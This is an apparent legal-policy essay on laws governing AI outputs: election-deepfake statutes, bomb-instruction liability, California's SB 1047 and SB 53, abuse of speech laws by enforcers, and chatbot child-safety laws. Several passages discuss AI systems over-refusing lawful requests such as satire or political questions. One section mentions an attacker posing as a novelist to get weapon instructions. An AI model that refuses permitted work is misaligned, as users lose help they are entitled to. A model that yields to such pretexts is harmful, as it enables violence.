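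On 16 September 2026 Judge Susan Watters held that the law was probably unconstitutional. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports that she found the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored to Montana's compelling interest in protecting elections. Citing *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the U.S. Supreme Court restricted orders that protect people outside the lawsuit, she blocked enforcement only against Bartel and his committee, so everyone else in Montana still has to obey the law. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reported that the order cleared the way for Bartel and his committee's advertisements in the general election.

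### What satire exemptions and labels can do

Montana exempted "satire or parody" without defining either. On 20 August, the day before the hearing and four months after the first complaint, the commissioner, Christopher Gallus, concluded that Bartel's images were satire because they were "humorous or outlandish" (Ibrahim, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*, 2026). Bartel's lawyers objected in a press release that a citizen should not need months of proceedings and a federal lawsuit to learn that he may ridicule politicians (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, 2026).

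The dates support the lawyers, though the lawyers have an interest in the case. Gallus's conclusion also covered only the three existing complaints, as one of the lawyers pointed out in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*, so Bartel would have had to argue the point again over his next mailer. Watters held that the promised dismissals did not end the case. Vermont officials have also investigated a satirical video.

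A satire exemption helps only speakers who can wait for a court to apply it. It helps an AI developer even less, because whether an image is satire depends on context that the developer never sees. A user who asks an image generator for a picture of a senator holding a bag of cash may print it beside a joke or pass it off as a news photograph, and the request could be identical in both cases. A developer liable for the second use would probably refuse both requests, so the exemption would not protect people who needed the tool to make satire.

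California instead allowed satire only if it carried a label stating that the media had been manipulated for satire or parody. Its lawyers also argued that parody fell outside the act because nobody would take it for an authentic record, but they had earlier conceded that a voter might think the Harris video was real. Mendez found that the required lettering would fill the whole screen in many videos, and he wrote that the label "would kill the joke". When California offered to drop the size rule, he replied that the remaining rule would require labels on satire but not on fakes made to deceive.

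Hawaii required the label to stay on screen throughout a video, in letters as large as the largest other text. It also required edited pictures to include a citation of the original source. Montana's scripted label has a different fault: it must state that the image "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". Nobody would believe that a petrol pump had dispensed banknotes, so the label would have forced Bartel to make a false statement about his own leaflet.

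Labels leave the speech available, so they are less restrictive than a ban, and an honest campaign can easily comply. But they do little to stop someone who sets out to deceive, because that person will leave the label off or crop it out.

An output duty could improve on this by requiring every image generator to embed a hidden mark in every picture, whatever its subject. A 2024 California law, SB 942, takes this approach for large providers. The developer would not have to judge whether a picture showed a candidate or was a joke, and a court would be less likely to find that the state had singled out a topic or viewpoint. A newspaper could learn from the mark that software had made the picture, but a voter looking at a screenshot might not.

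### The states' case

The states have a better argument than their losses suggest. In both *Kohls* and the Hawaii case, their experts said that viewers remember political deepfakes even after a correction, and that the deepfakes spread too fast to rebut. Both judges preferred defamation suits as the remedy, but a suit may take years, and a candidate who wins one after polling day still doesn't win the election. Hawaii also argued that much of what it restricted was unprotected defamation.

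Park used that last argument against the state. If defamation law already covered the worst fakes, Hawaii had to show why that law was insufficient, and it had no evidence on the point. In response to the argument about speed, the plaintiffs' expert said that written lies spread quickly too. The state's expert agreed that education makes people better at spotting fakes and objected mainly that it would cost more. Park replied that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency.

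Education is a poor answer to a fake recording released on the eve of an election, and neither judge gave this problem much weight. But the statutes were not closely tailored to it either. Hawaii's restrictions ran from February of an election year to the general election in November, which leaves ample time to answer most fakes. A state that justifies its law by the lack of time for rebuttal would do better to cover only the last few days before an election, and to begin with false instructions about voting, which a court can check against the official calendar.

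### Bomb-making instructions and the speaker's purpose

The federal ban on teaching people to make bombs has no narrow list of forbidden information. Under 18 U.S.C. 842(p), enacted in 1999, it is a crime to teach the making or use of an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or to distribute information about making or using one, if the speaker intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to give such teaching or information to a particular person, knowing that the person intends to use it for such a crime.

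The statute covers information "pertaining to, in whole or in part", the making or use of these weapons, which includes many chemistry textbooks and every quarrying manual. The requirement of intent or knowledge keeps it from being overbroad, but it can still be hard to apply. In 2007 Rodney Coronado, an animal-rights activist, was tried for answering a question at a 2003 talk in San Diego about how he had once built an incendiary device. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and he later pleaded guilty.

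*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) applied similar reasoning to a civil claim. James Perry, a hired killer, murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled son and his nurse in Maryland. He had followed many of the instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that Paladin Press sold by mail. Paladin conceded, for its motion to end the case, that it had intended to help criminals, but argued that the First Amendment protected it anyway. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, disagreed and let the families sue for aiding and abetting murder.

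The court thought a jury could have inferred Paladin's intent without the concession, because the book had almost no use except in committing murder. But the court warned that the First Amendment might bar liability when a defendant only foresaw that someone could misuse information. Paladin settled in 1999, before trial.

An AI developer is in a much stronger position than Paladin. It sells a general tool, its rules usually forbid weapon-making instructions, and no employee knows what a given user plans. If its chatbot still gives a would-be bomber a working design, 842(p) does not apply to the developer, and *Rice* probably does not either. A legislature that wants to cover this case must drop the intent requirement or replace it.

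The United States restricts some technical information regardless of purpose. Mark and Scher describe how the Atomic Energy Act classifies sensitive nuclear research and consider a similar scheme for AI research. They expect courts to treat the AI scheme as a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before publication. Courts presume such orders unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

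A ban on information is hard to justify once the information is public. In 1979, a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. California's drafters later took this problem into account.

### "Critical harm" and "catastrophic risk"

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The corresponding term in SB 53 is "catastrophic risk". Both texts had to separate dangerous technical help from ordinary information, although neither forbids a particular reply.

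| | SB 1047, "critical harm" | SB 53, "catastrophic risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident |
| Damage | At least $500 million, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model's largely unsupervised crimes | More than $1 billion in one incident |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Creating or using one | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing one |
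| Other harms | "Other grave harms" of comparable severity | None beyond the listed cases, which also include unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, and loss of control |
| Excluded information | What an ordinary person could reasonably get from a source other than a covered model | What is public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model |

SB 53 is tighter because it replaced an undefined phrase with a number and dropped the catch-all, so a developer does not have to guess which other harms a regulator might consider comparable. "Expert-level" is still a matter of judgement, and experts will disagree about it.

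SB 1047's exclusion for public information covered anything available from a source other than another model large enough for the bill to cover, so a recipe from a small open model could have counted as public. SB 53 doesn't count information from any foundation model, which is a broader class, and it requires the public version to have a similar form. A model that combines facts from 40 scattered papers into one working procedure has therefore probably produced something new under SB 53, even though each fact was in a library. Under SB 1047, the question would have been whether an ordinary person could reasonably have found and assembled those facts.

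### Three invented prompts

Suppose a chatbot receives three requests. A chemistry student asks why some organophosphates are insecticides and others are nerve agents. A novelist asks for a scene in which a sacked chemist makes nerve agent in a rented garage. A third user asks for a full procedure for making nerve agent with supplies that will not attract attention, and says he wants to release it in a crowded station.

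None of the three laws would cover an answer to the student's question. A lecturer who answered it would have no criminal purpose and no knowledge of one, so 842(p) would not apply. The answer is in textbooks, so both California texts exclude it. A clause that simply banned "information about chemical weapons" would catch the answer, along with most lectures on how nerves work.

The novelist's request shows why a rule about replies must describe them precisely. A scene can convey the fumes, the improvised equipment and the chemist's fear without including a working procedure, and such a scene creates no risk under either definition. If the chatbot's reply includes a working procedure, the reply's purpose does not matter under the California definitions, because the same text would help a murderer. But a human expert who gave the novelist that procedure for his book would not violate 842(p),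 since neither of them intends an attack.

All of these drafters had the attacker's request in mind, but each law leaves part of it uncovered. A chemist who answered him would commit a crime under 842(p), but a developer that never saw the message would not. Under SB 1047, the developer could have been liable if it had released the model without reasonable precautions. The reply alone would not violate SB 53.

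Neither California text covers the reply if a similar procedure is already public, even though the man has announced a massacre. Federal law has no such exclusion, so a chemist who knowingly handed him a page from a library book would still be guilty. If he plans to poison three people instead of a station, his plan falls below SB 53's threshold and probably does not amount to "mass casualties".

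A sensible attacker would pretend to be a novelist. Rules based on the questioner's purpose protect students and writers but fail when the questioner lies. Rules based on the reply don't depend on the questioner's honesty, but they treat everyone who asks as a possible attacker, so they can cover only replies that almost no honest person needs.

### What the drafting tools leave out

A closed list is the simplest of the tools that these cases favour. It has no catch-all, and each item describes what a text or picture contains, not how its audience will react. Mendez's suggestion about false voting dates and places meets both conditions, while "reasonably likely to harm electoral prospects" does not. However, a closed list covers nothing its authors failed to foresee. A ban limited to voting instructions would not cover a convincing fake confession by a candidate, which would be left to defamation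 law. Even a precisely worded item can catch lawful pictures, as Minnesota's nudification ban does when the subject consents.

A threshold sets how much harm is enough. In *Kohls*, Mendez cited an appeals court's remark that a ban on practices "likely to harm" was vague partly because it specified no threshold. SB 53 sets one at 50 people. A developer still can't tell from a threshold which replies would lead to that much harm, so it works better for deciding which risks to test for than for judging a single answer. It also leaves out the poisoner with three victims, the domestic bomber and every suicide.

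Exemptions for particular kinds of lawful speech are most useful when a developer can apply them without knowing the user's purpose. Staff can research before release whether a procedure is in a public source, but whether a picture is satire usually depends on what the user does with it later. The exclusion for public information has a serious drawback, because a chatbot can find an obscure recipe, explain it and correct the reader's mistakes. The phrase "substantially similar form" in SB 53 may mean that the law still covers some of that help. A drafter could cover more of it by excluding only the information itself, not personal coaching.

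Borrowed definitions bring settled meanings with them, but also requirements that a developer will rarely meet, such as the intent in 842(p). A drafter can sometimes find a substitute. Federal law makes it a crime to help someone whose violent plan the speaker knows about, and a chatbot user sometimes states the plan in the conversation. An invented clause might read:

> A developer shall take reasonable measures to prevent its system from giving instructions for making or using an explosive, or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, to a user who has stated in the conversation that they intend to injure another person with it.

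This clause depends on what the user has said rather than on what the developer knows. It needs no casualty threshold and no exclusion for public information, because someone who has announced an attack has little claim even to a summary of public information. It doesn't affect the student, or the novelist if the developer's system can tell a character's threat from the user's own. If replies are speech, the clause is still content-based, but it covers so little lawful speech that a state could make a serious case for it under strict scrutiny. It does not cover an attacker who keeps his plans to himself.

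## How enforcers have used speech laws against critics, and how drafting can limit it

Even when a duty applies only after a user announces an attack, an official decides which developer to investigate, what to demand and when. Opponents of output duties fear that officials will use this discretion against speech they dislike. Supporters answer that narrow wording and procedural limits can prevent most of this abuse.

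Not every alarming case is an abuse of power. An official may apply a repressive law as lawmakers intended, and the target of an honest investigation may wrongly suspect a political motive. Proving abuse requires a finding by a court or another independent body, and few of the best-known cases have one.

### India's section 66A

In 2008, India's Parliament added section 66A to the Information Technology Act, making it a crime to send anything "grossly offensive" or of "menacing character" by computer or phone. The section also covered persistently sending information known to be false in order to cause, among other things, "annoyance", "inconvenience" or "ill will". The maximum sentence was three years in prison.

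In April 2012 police in Kolkata arrested Ambikesh Mahapatra, a chemistry professor who had forwarded a cartoon mocking Mamata Banerjee, West Bengal's chief minister. West Bengal's human rights commission found fault with the police and recommended that he receive compensation. That November, police near Mumbai arrested Shaheen Dhada, who had asked on Facebook why the city should shut down to mourn the politician Bal Thackeray. They also arrested a friend who had clicked "like" on the post.

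The central government responded to the outcry in January 2013 by advising police to get a senior officer's approval before arresting anyone under the section. The Supreme Court of India told the states to follow this advice, but arrests continued. In March 2015 police in Uttar Pradesh arrested a teenager over a Facebook post that attributed inflammatory remarks to a state minister. Senior officers' approval was a weak check because they belonged to the same police forces and answered to the same politicians.

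Shreya Singhal, a law student, challenged the section soon after Dhada's arrest. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court of India struck it down as vague and overbroad, quoting the American test from *Grayned*. The justices noted that English judges had reached opposite conclusions about whether the same message was "grossly offensive", and reasoned that if trained judges could not agree, neither citizens nor police could know what the words covered. The government promised to apply the section reasonably, but the court held that a promise could not save an invalid law. The U.S. Supreme Court had rejected a similar assurance in *United States v. Stevens*.

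Police kept using section 66A after the 2015 ruling. In 2021 the People's Union for Civil Liberties, a civil-rights group, gave the court figures from 11 states showing 1,307 new cases since the ruling, and 745 cases still pending. Justice Rohinton Nariman, who had written the ruling, called this shocking. The government's lawyer said that printed copies of the act still contained the section, with only a footnote about the ruling. In October 2022 the court again ordered police to stop using it. Mahapatra's case did not end until January 2023, almost eight years after the court struck down the law under which police had arrested him.

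These later cases were plainly unlawful, though many officers may have brought them because they had never read the footnote, not because they wanted to punish critics. A legislature can reduce the risk of such cases by giving a speech law an expiry date and requiring prosecutors to drop pending cases if a court strikes the law down.

### The human-rights test: "prescribed by law"

Most countries judge speech laws by a human-rights test that resembles the American vagueness doctrine. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, allows limits on expression only if they are "provided by law" and necessary for a listed purpose, such as protecting other people's reputations or public order. The European Convention on Human Rights uses the phrase "prescribed by law". The United States has ratified the UN treaty, but its courts do not apply Article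 19 directly.

The European Court of Human Rights explained the phrase in *Sunday Times v. United Kingdom* (1979), after an English court had stopped the newspaper from publishing an article about the drug thalidomide. It held that the public must be able to find the law, and that the law must be precise enough for people to foresee the consequences of what they do, with legal advice if necessary. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, added that a law may not give officials unfettered discretion to restrict expression. These requirements address nearly the same two faults identified in *Grayned*, a lack of fair notice and a lack of standards for enforcers.

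| | U.S. vagueness doctrine | "Prescribed by law" in the European Court |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A person of ordinary intelligence must have a fair chance to know what the law forbids | A person must be able to foresee the consequences to a reasonable degree, with advice if necessary |
| Officials' discretion | The law must contain explicit standards | The law must contain standards and adequate safeguards against arbitrary use |
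| When a court decides | Often before anyone enforces the law | Usually after enforcement, and after the applicant has used the national courts |
| If the law fails | The court can block it | The court finds a violation, which the state must remedy |
| If the law passes | The challenger may still argue overbreadth or that the law fails the scrutiny tests | The court asks whether the limit had a legitimate aim and was necessary |

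The European test allows looser wording. In *Sunday Times*, the court accepted the unwritten English law of contempt as "law" and ruled for the newspaper because the ban was unnecessary. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), it held that a news website could have foreseen, with a lawyer's help, that it might be liable for readers' comments. A developer with a legal department would therefore find it hard to defeat a phrase like "reasonable care" for vagueness alone.

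The European test can be stricter about procedure than American vagueness rulings, which mostly concern a statute's words. *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012) arose after a Turkish court blocked all of Google Sites, a web-hosting service, to suppress one page that insulted Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the republic's founder. The block also cut off a student's academic website. The European Court held that Turkey's law fell short partly because judges reviewing such blocks had no adequate means of preventing abuse. Under this test, a rule must limit its enforcers to count as law.

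### Turkey, China and laws that work as intended

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, answered Turkish users on X with vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Atatürk. Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation, and on 9 July a court blocked access in Turkey to about 50 of the posts. The order is a poor example of a state silencing criticism, because the replies were mostly abuse rather than argument and the court did not block the whole service.

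The order against Grok was ordinary enforcement of a Turkish law that makes insulting the president a crime, with a sentence of one to four years. Prosecutors opened more than 31,000 investigations under the law in 2020 alone, and courts convicted more than 3,000 people. The European Court of Human Rights had already found the law incompatible with free expression in *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), where it ruled for a man who had received a suspended sentence over two Facebook posts. It held that a head of state may not have special protection from criticism and that Turkey should change the law. A developer that wants to avoid trouble in Turkey can make its system refuse to discuss the president.

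China's interim rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, put the duty directly on developers. They require providers of services to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Their systems may not produce content that, among other things, incites people to overturn the socialist system or harms the country's image. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

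"Core socialist values" is as vague as anything in section 66A, but the authorities have explained it in unusual detail. A 2024 document from a national standards committee tells developers to test their systems with at least 2,000 questions. A system must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a second set on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. A developer therefore cannot comply by making its chatbot refuse all questions about politics.

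This cap on refusals is useful because output duties elsewhere usually give developers no reason to answer difficult but lawful questions. The rest of the Chinese document shows that clarity alone does not protect speech, since a company can measure its compliance to the percentage point and still have to suppress lawful criticism. Free-speech lawyers who cite China have a good argument against giving governments power over political answers. But the Chinese authorities are using their rules as intended, so the case is not evidence that officials would misuse a narrow duty about bomb-making.

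### Vermont and the dumpster video

Vermont offers a better test of narrow drafting. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the use of synthetic media in elections* (2026), known as Act 75, requires a label on certain AI-made or manipulated media in the 90 days before an election. It covers only media that a reasonable person would take for a realistic representation and that either injures a candidate's reputation or is meant to sway an election with materially false information. The duty applies only to people who know the media is deceptive, and satire and parody are exempt.

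On 7 June 2026 Hank Poitras, who posts videos as "Planet Hank", published an AI-generated clip about Vermont's race for Congress. In it, Mark Coester, a Republican challenger, criticises Representative Becca Balint outside the state house, scoops her up in an excavator and drops her into a dumpster. A narrator asks viewers to "Help Vermont take out the trash". Robinson (2026), in *Content creator ‘Planet Hank’ sues Vermont attorney general over AI video probe*, reported that the video had no label.

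Five days later Attorney General Charity Clark's office sent Poitras a civil investigative demand, an order to produce information that an official can issue without first filing a case. The Vermont newspaper Seven Days reported that the office asked whether he had made the video, which AI tools and prompts he had used, whether he had meant it to look real and who else was involved. The demand also mentioned criminal prosecution. That threat is partly the legislature's doing, because Act 75 requires every such notice to state that a knowing and intentional violation is subject to prosecution.

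The attorney general's office offered to end the investigation if Poitras added the disclosure. He sued in federal court instead, and in September Judge William Sessions granted a preliminary injunction against the investigation. WCBM's *Democrat AG Targeted a Content Creator for Bashing Leftist Candidate* (2026), a partisan account, quotes passages of the ruling in which Sessions stressed the video's "ridiculous nature". He thought the state's concern for honest elections carried little weight against an unrealistic, satirical clip.

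The ruling, though preliminary, is good evidence that the investigation went too far. It does not prove that Clark wanted to protect a political ally. Poitras alleged this because Clark and Balint are both Democrats and because the office's questions mentioned Balint but not Coester. The questions have an innocent explanation, which is that the video promoted Coester, who shared it and found it "hilarious", so nobody had reason to investigate harm to his reputation. Poitras's lawyer is a former vice chair of the state Republican Party, which doesn't make the allegation false but is a reason to ask for evidence.

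Whatever the motive, two parts of Act 75 should have protected the video, since it was satire and a reasonable person would not have taken it for a realistic representation. Neither part prevented the demand, because the act lets the attorney general investigate whenever there is "reason to believe" that someone has violated it. Poitras had to hire a lawyer and persuade a judge before an exemption helped him.

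Coleman (2025) had warned legislators in *FIRE Testimony in Opposition to S 23* that the bill was "ripe for abuse" and that complaints alone could make criticism too expensive. The draft he criticised would have covered people who "should have known" that media was deceptive. The legislature improved the bill by removing those words and leaving only actual knowledge, but the investigation happened anyway.

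### Missouri, Texas and the laws officials already have

Even if a legislature drafts an output duty perfectly, officials can still use older laws against a chatbot's opinions. On 9 July 2025, the day of the Turkish order, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a conservative media group had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. According to Bailey (2025), three chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot, put Donald Trump last and one refused to answer.

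The letter to Microsoft cites the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, a consumer-protection law against false advertising and deception. Its theory is that companies present their chatbots as neutral sources of fact, so a biased answer may deceive customers. It asks for "voluntary compliance" with four requests, including one for all documents about the training data, weighting or design that led the chatbot to rank Trump unfavourably.

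The theory is partly legitimate, since a company that falsely advertised its chatbot as politically neutral might well be deceiving its customers. But the letter quotes no advertisement, and there is no correct ranking of presidents for an advertisement to misrepresent. The facts are also uncertain, since the Missouri Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* names ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini as the chatbots that ranked Trump last, but not Copilot.

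Brown (2025), in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, argued that the letters were meant to burden the companies and find embarrassing documents rather than to win a case. Kazaryan and Haek contrasted the letters with a lawsuit in which Bailey himself accused the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to remove posts. No court has ruled on the letters, so the claim that they amount to unlawful coercion remains an allegation. Bailey's purpose is much easier to infer than Clark's, because he named the president in the letters and complained about his ranking.

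In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the main precedent, a New York regulator had allegedly pressed insurers to stop doing business with the National Rifle Association because of its advocacy for gun rights. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use their powers over companies to punish or suppress speech indirectly. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor interviewed in Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, applied the same principle to Missouri Attorney General Andrew Bailey. She said he may enforce consumer law but may not use the threat of it to change how a chatbot ranks a president.

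Another law professor, Evelyn Douek, told Platformer that such precedents may not protect users, because a company may think it safer to appease an official than to sue him and win. Users would never know if a company had quietly changed its chatbot's answers to avoid a dispute. Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta declined to comment or did not respond when Platformer asked about the letters.

Texas comes closer to a proven case. In June 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked Texas attorney general Ken Paxton from pursuing a lawsuit against ActBlue, a Democratic fundraising platform (Stearns, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*). Paxton, then running for the U.S. Senate, had accused ActBlue of deceptive trade practices. *Federal court blocks Texas AG lawsuit against Democratic fundraising platform* (JURIST, 2026) reports that the judge concluded Paxton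 was really retaliating against ActBlue for handling donations to his opponent.

Courts have also blocked demands for documents that officials make before filing a lawsuit. In late 2023 Paxton demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that had reported on advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts on X. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker records that a federal court blocked the demand in April 2024, after Bailey had sent the group a similar one. An appeals court upheld the order against Paxton in 2025. In October 2025 another federal judge blocked a demand by Virginia's attorney general for the donor lists of American Muslims for Palestine, an advocacy group.

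Both sides can use these cases, though none involved a duty on AI outputs. An opponent can say that officials who stretch consumer law to cover a fundraising platform would also stretch a law written for chatbots. A supporter can answer that officials already have these powers, so a narrow duty adds little danger.

The federal government has used its power as a customer to influence what language models say. In July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The second principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The only ideology the order gives as an example is diversity, equity and inclusion. A supplier that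 breaks its contract terms can lose the contract and have to pay for the system's removal.

The order does not fine anyone or cover what chatbots tell the public, and a government has wide freedom to decide what it buys. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress could not use anti-AIDS funding to control what recipients said outside the funded programme. By the same reasoning, an agency could require neutral answers from its own system but not from the version sold to everyone else, though a developer might train one model for both. The order is best described as government purchasing on terms that favour one side of a political dispute. It could become an abuse if an agency used those terms to punish a company for what its public chatbot says.

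### Which safeguards the record supports

In Vermont, Missouri and Virginia, the trouble started with a demand for information, before any official had filed a case. Limits on such demands therefore have the strongest support. Demands to AI developers can be especially burdensome, since a request for all documents about why a model gave one answer could cover most of its training records. An invented clause might read:

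> Before demanding documents or testimony about a system's output, under this act or any other state law, the attorney general shall obtain a court's permission. The application shall identify the output and the provision it appears to violate, and explain why no exemption applies. The recipient may object within 21 days and need not respond to the demand until the court has ruled. If the attorney general would not have made the demand but for the viewpoint of an output, the court shall refuse it and order the state to pay the recipient's legal costs.

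Under this clause, Clark's office would have had to explain to a judge why the dumpster video was not satire before Poitras had to answer anything. The words "any other law of the state" matter most for Missouri, because Bailey relied on consumer law. His office would have had to identify a provision that a ranking of presidents could violate.

The clause would not bring a polite request that demands nothing before a court, and Bailey's letter requested "voluntary compliance". A legislature could require the state to publish every letter it sends to a developer about its system's outputs, so that customers and journalists at least know about the pressure. Publication would also let a defendant check whether the attorney general had investigated supporters of both parties.

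Fast court review also has support, but its design matters. Act 75 lets anyone aggrieved by an investigation go to a state court, which must give the case priority over most others. Poitras went to federal court instead and waited about two months for an injunction, which came about a month after the primary election his video concerned. In India, the challenge to section 66A took more than two years. A useful rule would set a deadline for the judge and let the recipient of a demand for information withhold answers until the judge rules. Speed alone does not protect speakers, since Turkish courts can block posts very quickly without hearing from the people who wrote them.

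A bar on viewpoint-based enforcement mostly repeats what the First Amendment already requires. It is still worth including if it adds a consequence, such as legal costs, because the constitutional rule alone did not stop Missouri from sending its letters. The bar would help in the plainest cases but much less where, as in Vermont, the official can point to a neutral reason. States have obtained a similar promise from the federal government in a court-approved settlement that forbids federal officials to coerce social media companies into censoring Americans. The settlement, announced in the Missouri Attorney General's Office's *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory*, does not bind state attorneys general.

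Replacing a partisan attorney general with an independent enforcer removes one motive for abuse, but American examples show that a bad procedure can still burden the accused. Ohio sent complaints about false campaign statements to a commission with equal numbers from the two main parties and one unaffiliated member. In 2010 Representative Steve Driehaus complained about a planned billboard that accused him of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. A panel of the commission found probable cause, and the billboard's owner refused to put up the advertisement. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, struck down the law in 2016. Coleman cites the court's concern that candidates could time complaints to burden their opponents just before an election. Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices, who serves a single fixed term, took four months to conclude that the pride-flag mailers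 were satire.

Notice and time to correct, as in Texas's HB 149, work well for duties that concern technical faults. A developer that learns a certain phrasing defeats its filter can fix the problem without giving up any lawful speech. When the speech itself is lawful, the same offer pressures the speaker to change it. Clark's office, for example, gave Poitras a chance to correct his video by labelling a joke. A statute that allows time to correct should therefore also let the recipient contest the accusation without losing that time.

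Safe harbours are harder to judge because none of these cases tested one. They should depend on facts the developer can prove, such as having run and published a set of tests, because an official can use the threat of removing a safe harbour as another means of pressure. Bailey's letter, for example, suggested that Microsoft might lose its "safe harbor" under Section 230 over biased answers, although that immunity does not depend on political neutrality.

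Penalty caps did little to protect any of these targets. The maximum fine for a first violation in Vermont is normally $1,000, which is probably less than Poitras would have had to pay a lawyer. The Missouri letters mention no penalty. Caps matter more for developers, because an official who can seek $500,000 for each forbidden image can frighten a company just by asking a question.

### What private lawsuits change

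A legislature that distrusts its attorney general can let injured people enforce the law through lawsuits instead. Private plaintiffs cannot issue investigative demands, so they must file a complaint that a judge can dismiss, and they usually get documents only if the complaint survives. In many states, a defendant can also file a special early motion against a lawsuit that targets speech on public matters, and recover legal costs if the motion succeeds.

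Private enforcement has its own dangers. Ohio's process began with private complaints, and Driehaus stopped a billboard without winning a case. Laws like California's election-deepfake statute let almost anyone who saw a video sue, so a speaker faces thousands of possible opponents instead of one official who might be biased. Act 75 is much better because only a candidate whom the media at issue misrepresents can sue, and only for an order against further distribution. But such an order would stop political speech during a campaign, and a candidate has an obvious interest in asking for one.

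Private enforcement can also make a bad law harder to challenge, because a developer has almost nobody to sue in advance if no official enforces the law. The developer would have to break the law and wait to be sued, and a cautious developer would not take that risk. Texas used this design for its 2021 abortion law, and the U.S. Supreme Court allowed only a narrow part of the challenge to proceed in *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021).

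Enforcers are less able to use a speech law against critics if only people the output injured can sue, and only for actual losses. This limit would work for a victim of defamation or a family like Sewell Setzer's.

### Victims who need a strong enforcer

The strongest objection to all these limits is that they protect companies as well as critics. Victims of undressing apps often do not know who altered their photographs and cannot afford to trace an anonymous operator abroad. An attorney general can demand records, pay investigators and combine hundreds of complaints that would each be too small for a lawyer to take. If a developer can delay every demand for weeks, the images will spread in the meantime. A safety regulator that needs a judge's permission to read test results may learn of a fault only after it has injured someone.

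Libel and privacy law don't help people who can't find the defendant, even in the worst cases those laws cover. The limits on enforcers could account for this, because they need not be the same for every output. Whether an image undresses a real person without consent has nothing to do with its political viewpoint, and a request for test results on suicide instructions doesn't involve political viewpoint either. The clause on demands could exempt both and let a judge immediately order a company to preserve records or remove an image. Videos of candidates and answers about presidents would keep the full protection.

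Vermont lost little by having its investigation blocked. Flanders (2026), in *AI Political Ads Are Proliferating in Vermont, but Are Clearly Fakes*, found in October that candidates were using AI to make cheap advertisements, but that nobody had tried to pass the images off as real. The philosopher Randall Harp told Flavin (2026), in *Vermont's 'slopaganda' problem*, that even obvious fakes could have a cumulative effect on viewers, as retouched photographs in fashion magazines do. He may be right, but no enforcer could identify which fake had caused the harm.

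Governments also defend broad powers by saying they protect victims. In November 2020 the Indian state of Kerala made it a crime to send threatening, abusive or humiliating content, and said the law would protect women from online harassment. Critics compared it with section 66A, and the state's leader abandoned it within days. A narrower offence against threats and sexual abuse would have helped these women without giving police power over people who insult politicians.

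## Current chatbot laws and bills tested, and one clause redrafted

Most of the recent chatbot laws aim to protect children. In 2026 Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon passed laws on how chatbots may interact with people, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). California had acted in 2025, and New York went further than any of them in October 2026. No court appears to have ruled on the chatbot texts below, so every comparison with wording that judges have blocked or upheld is an inference.

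### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across conversations. Operators may offer a companion chatbot only if they have a protocol to stop it from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, and operators must publish details of the protocol.

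An operator breaks this rule by having no protocol, whatever its chatbot has said, so a court could check compliance much as it would under SB 53, California's law on frontier models. The description of what the protocol must prevent is less precise. A chatbot can talk about "suicidal ideation" but cannot produce it, and a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* is arguably "suicide content". An operator that reads the phrase broadly will block lawful replies, as Barthold predicted, but the act does not penalise one that reads it sensibly.

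SB 243 adds three duties toward a user the operator "knows is a minor". The operator must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user of this every three hours and suggest a break, and take "reasonable measures" to prevent the chatbot from producing images of sexually explicit conduct or "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually ...".

The duty on sexual outputs is the best-drafted output duty in these texts. A developer can recognise both outputs it covers without predicting how a user will react. The definition of sexually explicit conduct comes from federal criminal law, and a careful operator is not liable if a prohibited reply gets through. But the duty does not cover a chatbot that describes sex to a child at length without telling the child to do anything. Sewell Setzer's conversations with his chatbot, which his mother's lawsuit described as sexual, might not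 have violated it. The duty also does not apply to an operator that never learns its users' ages.

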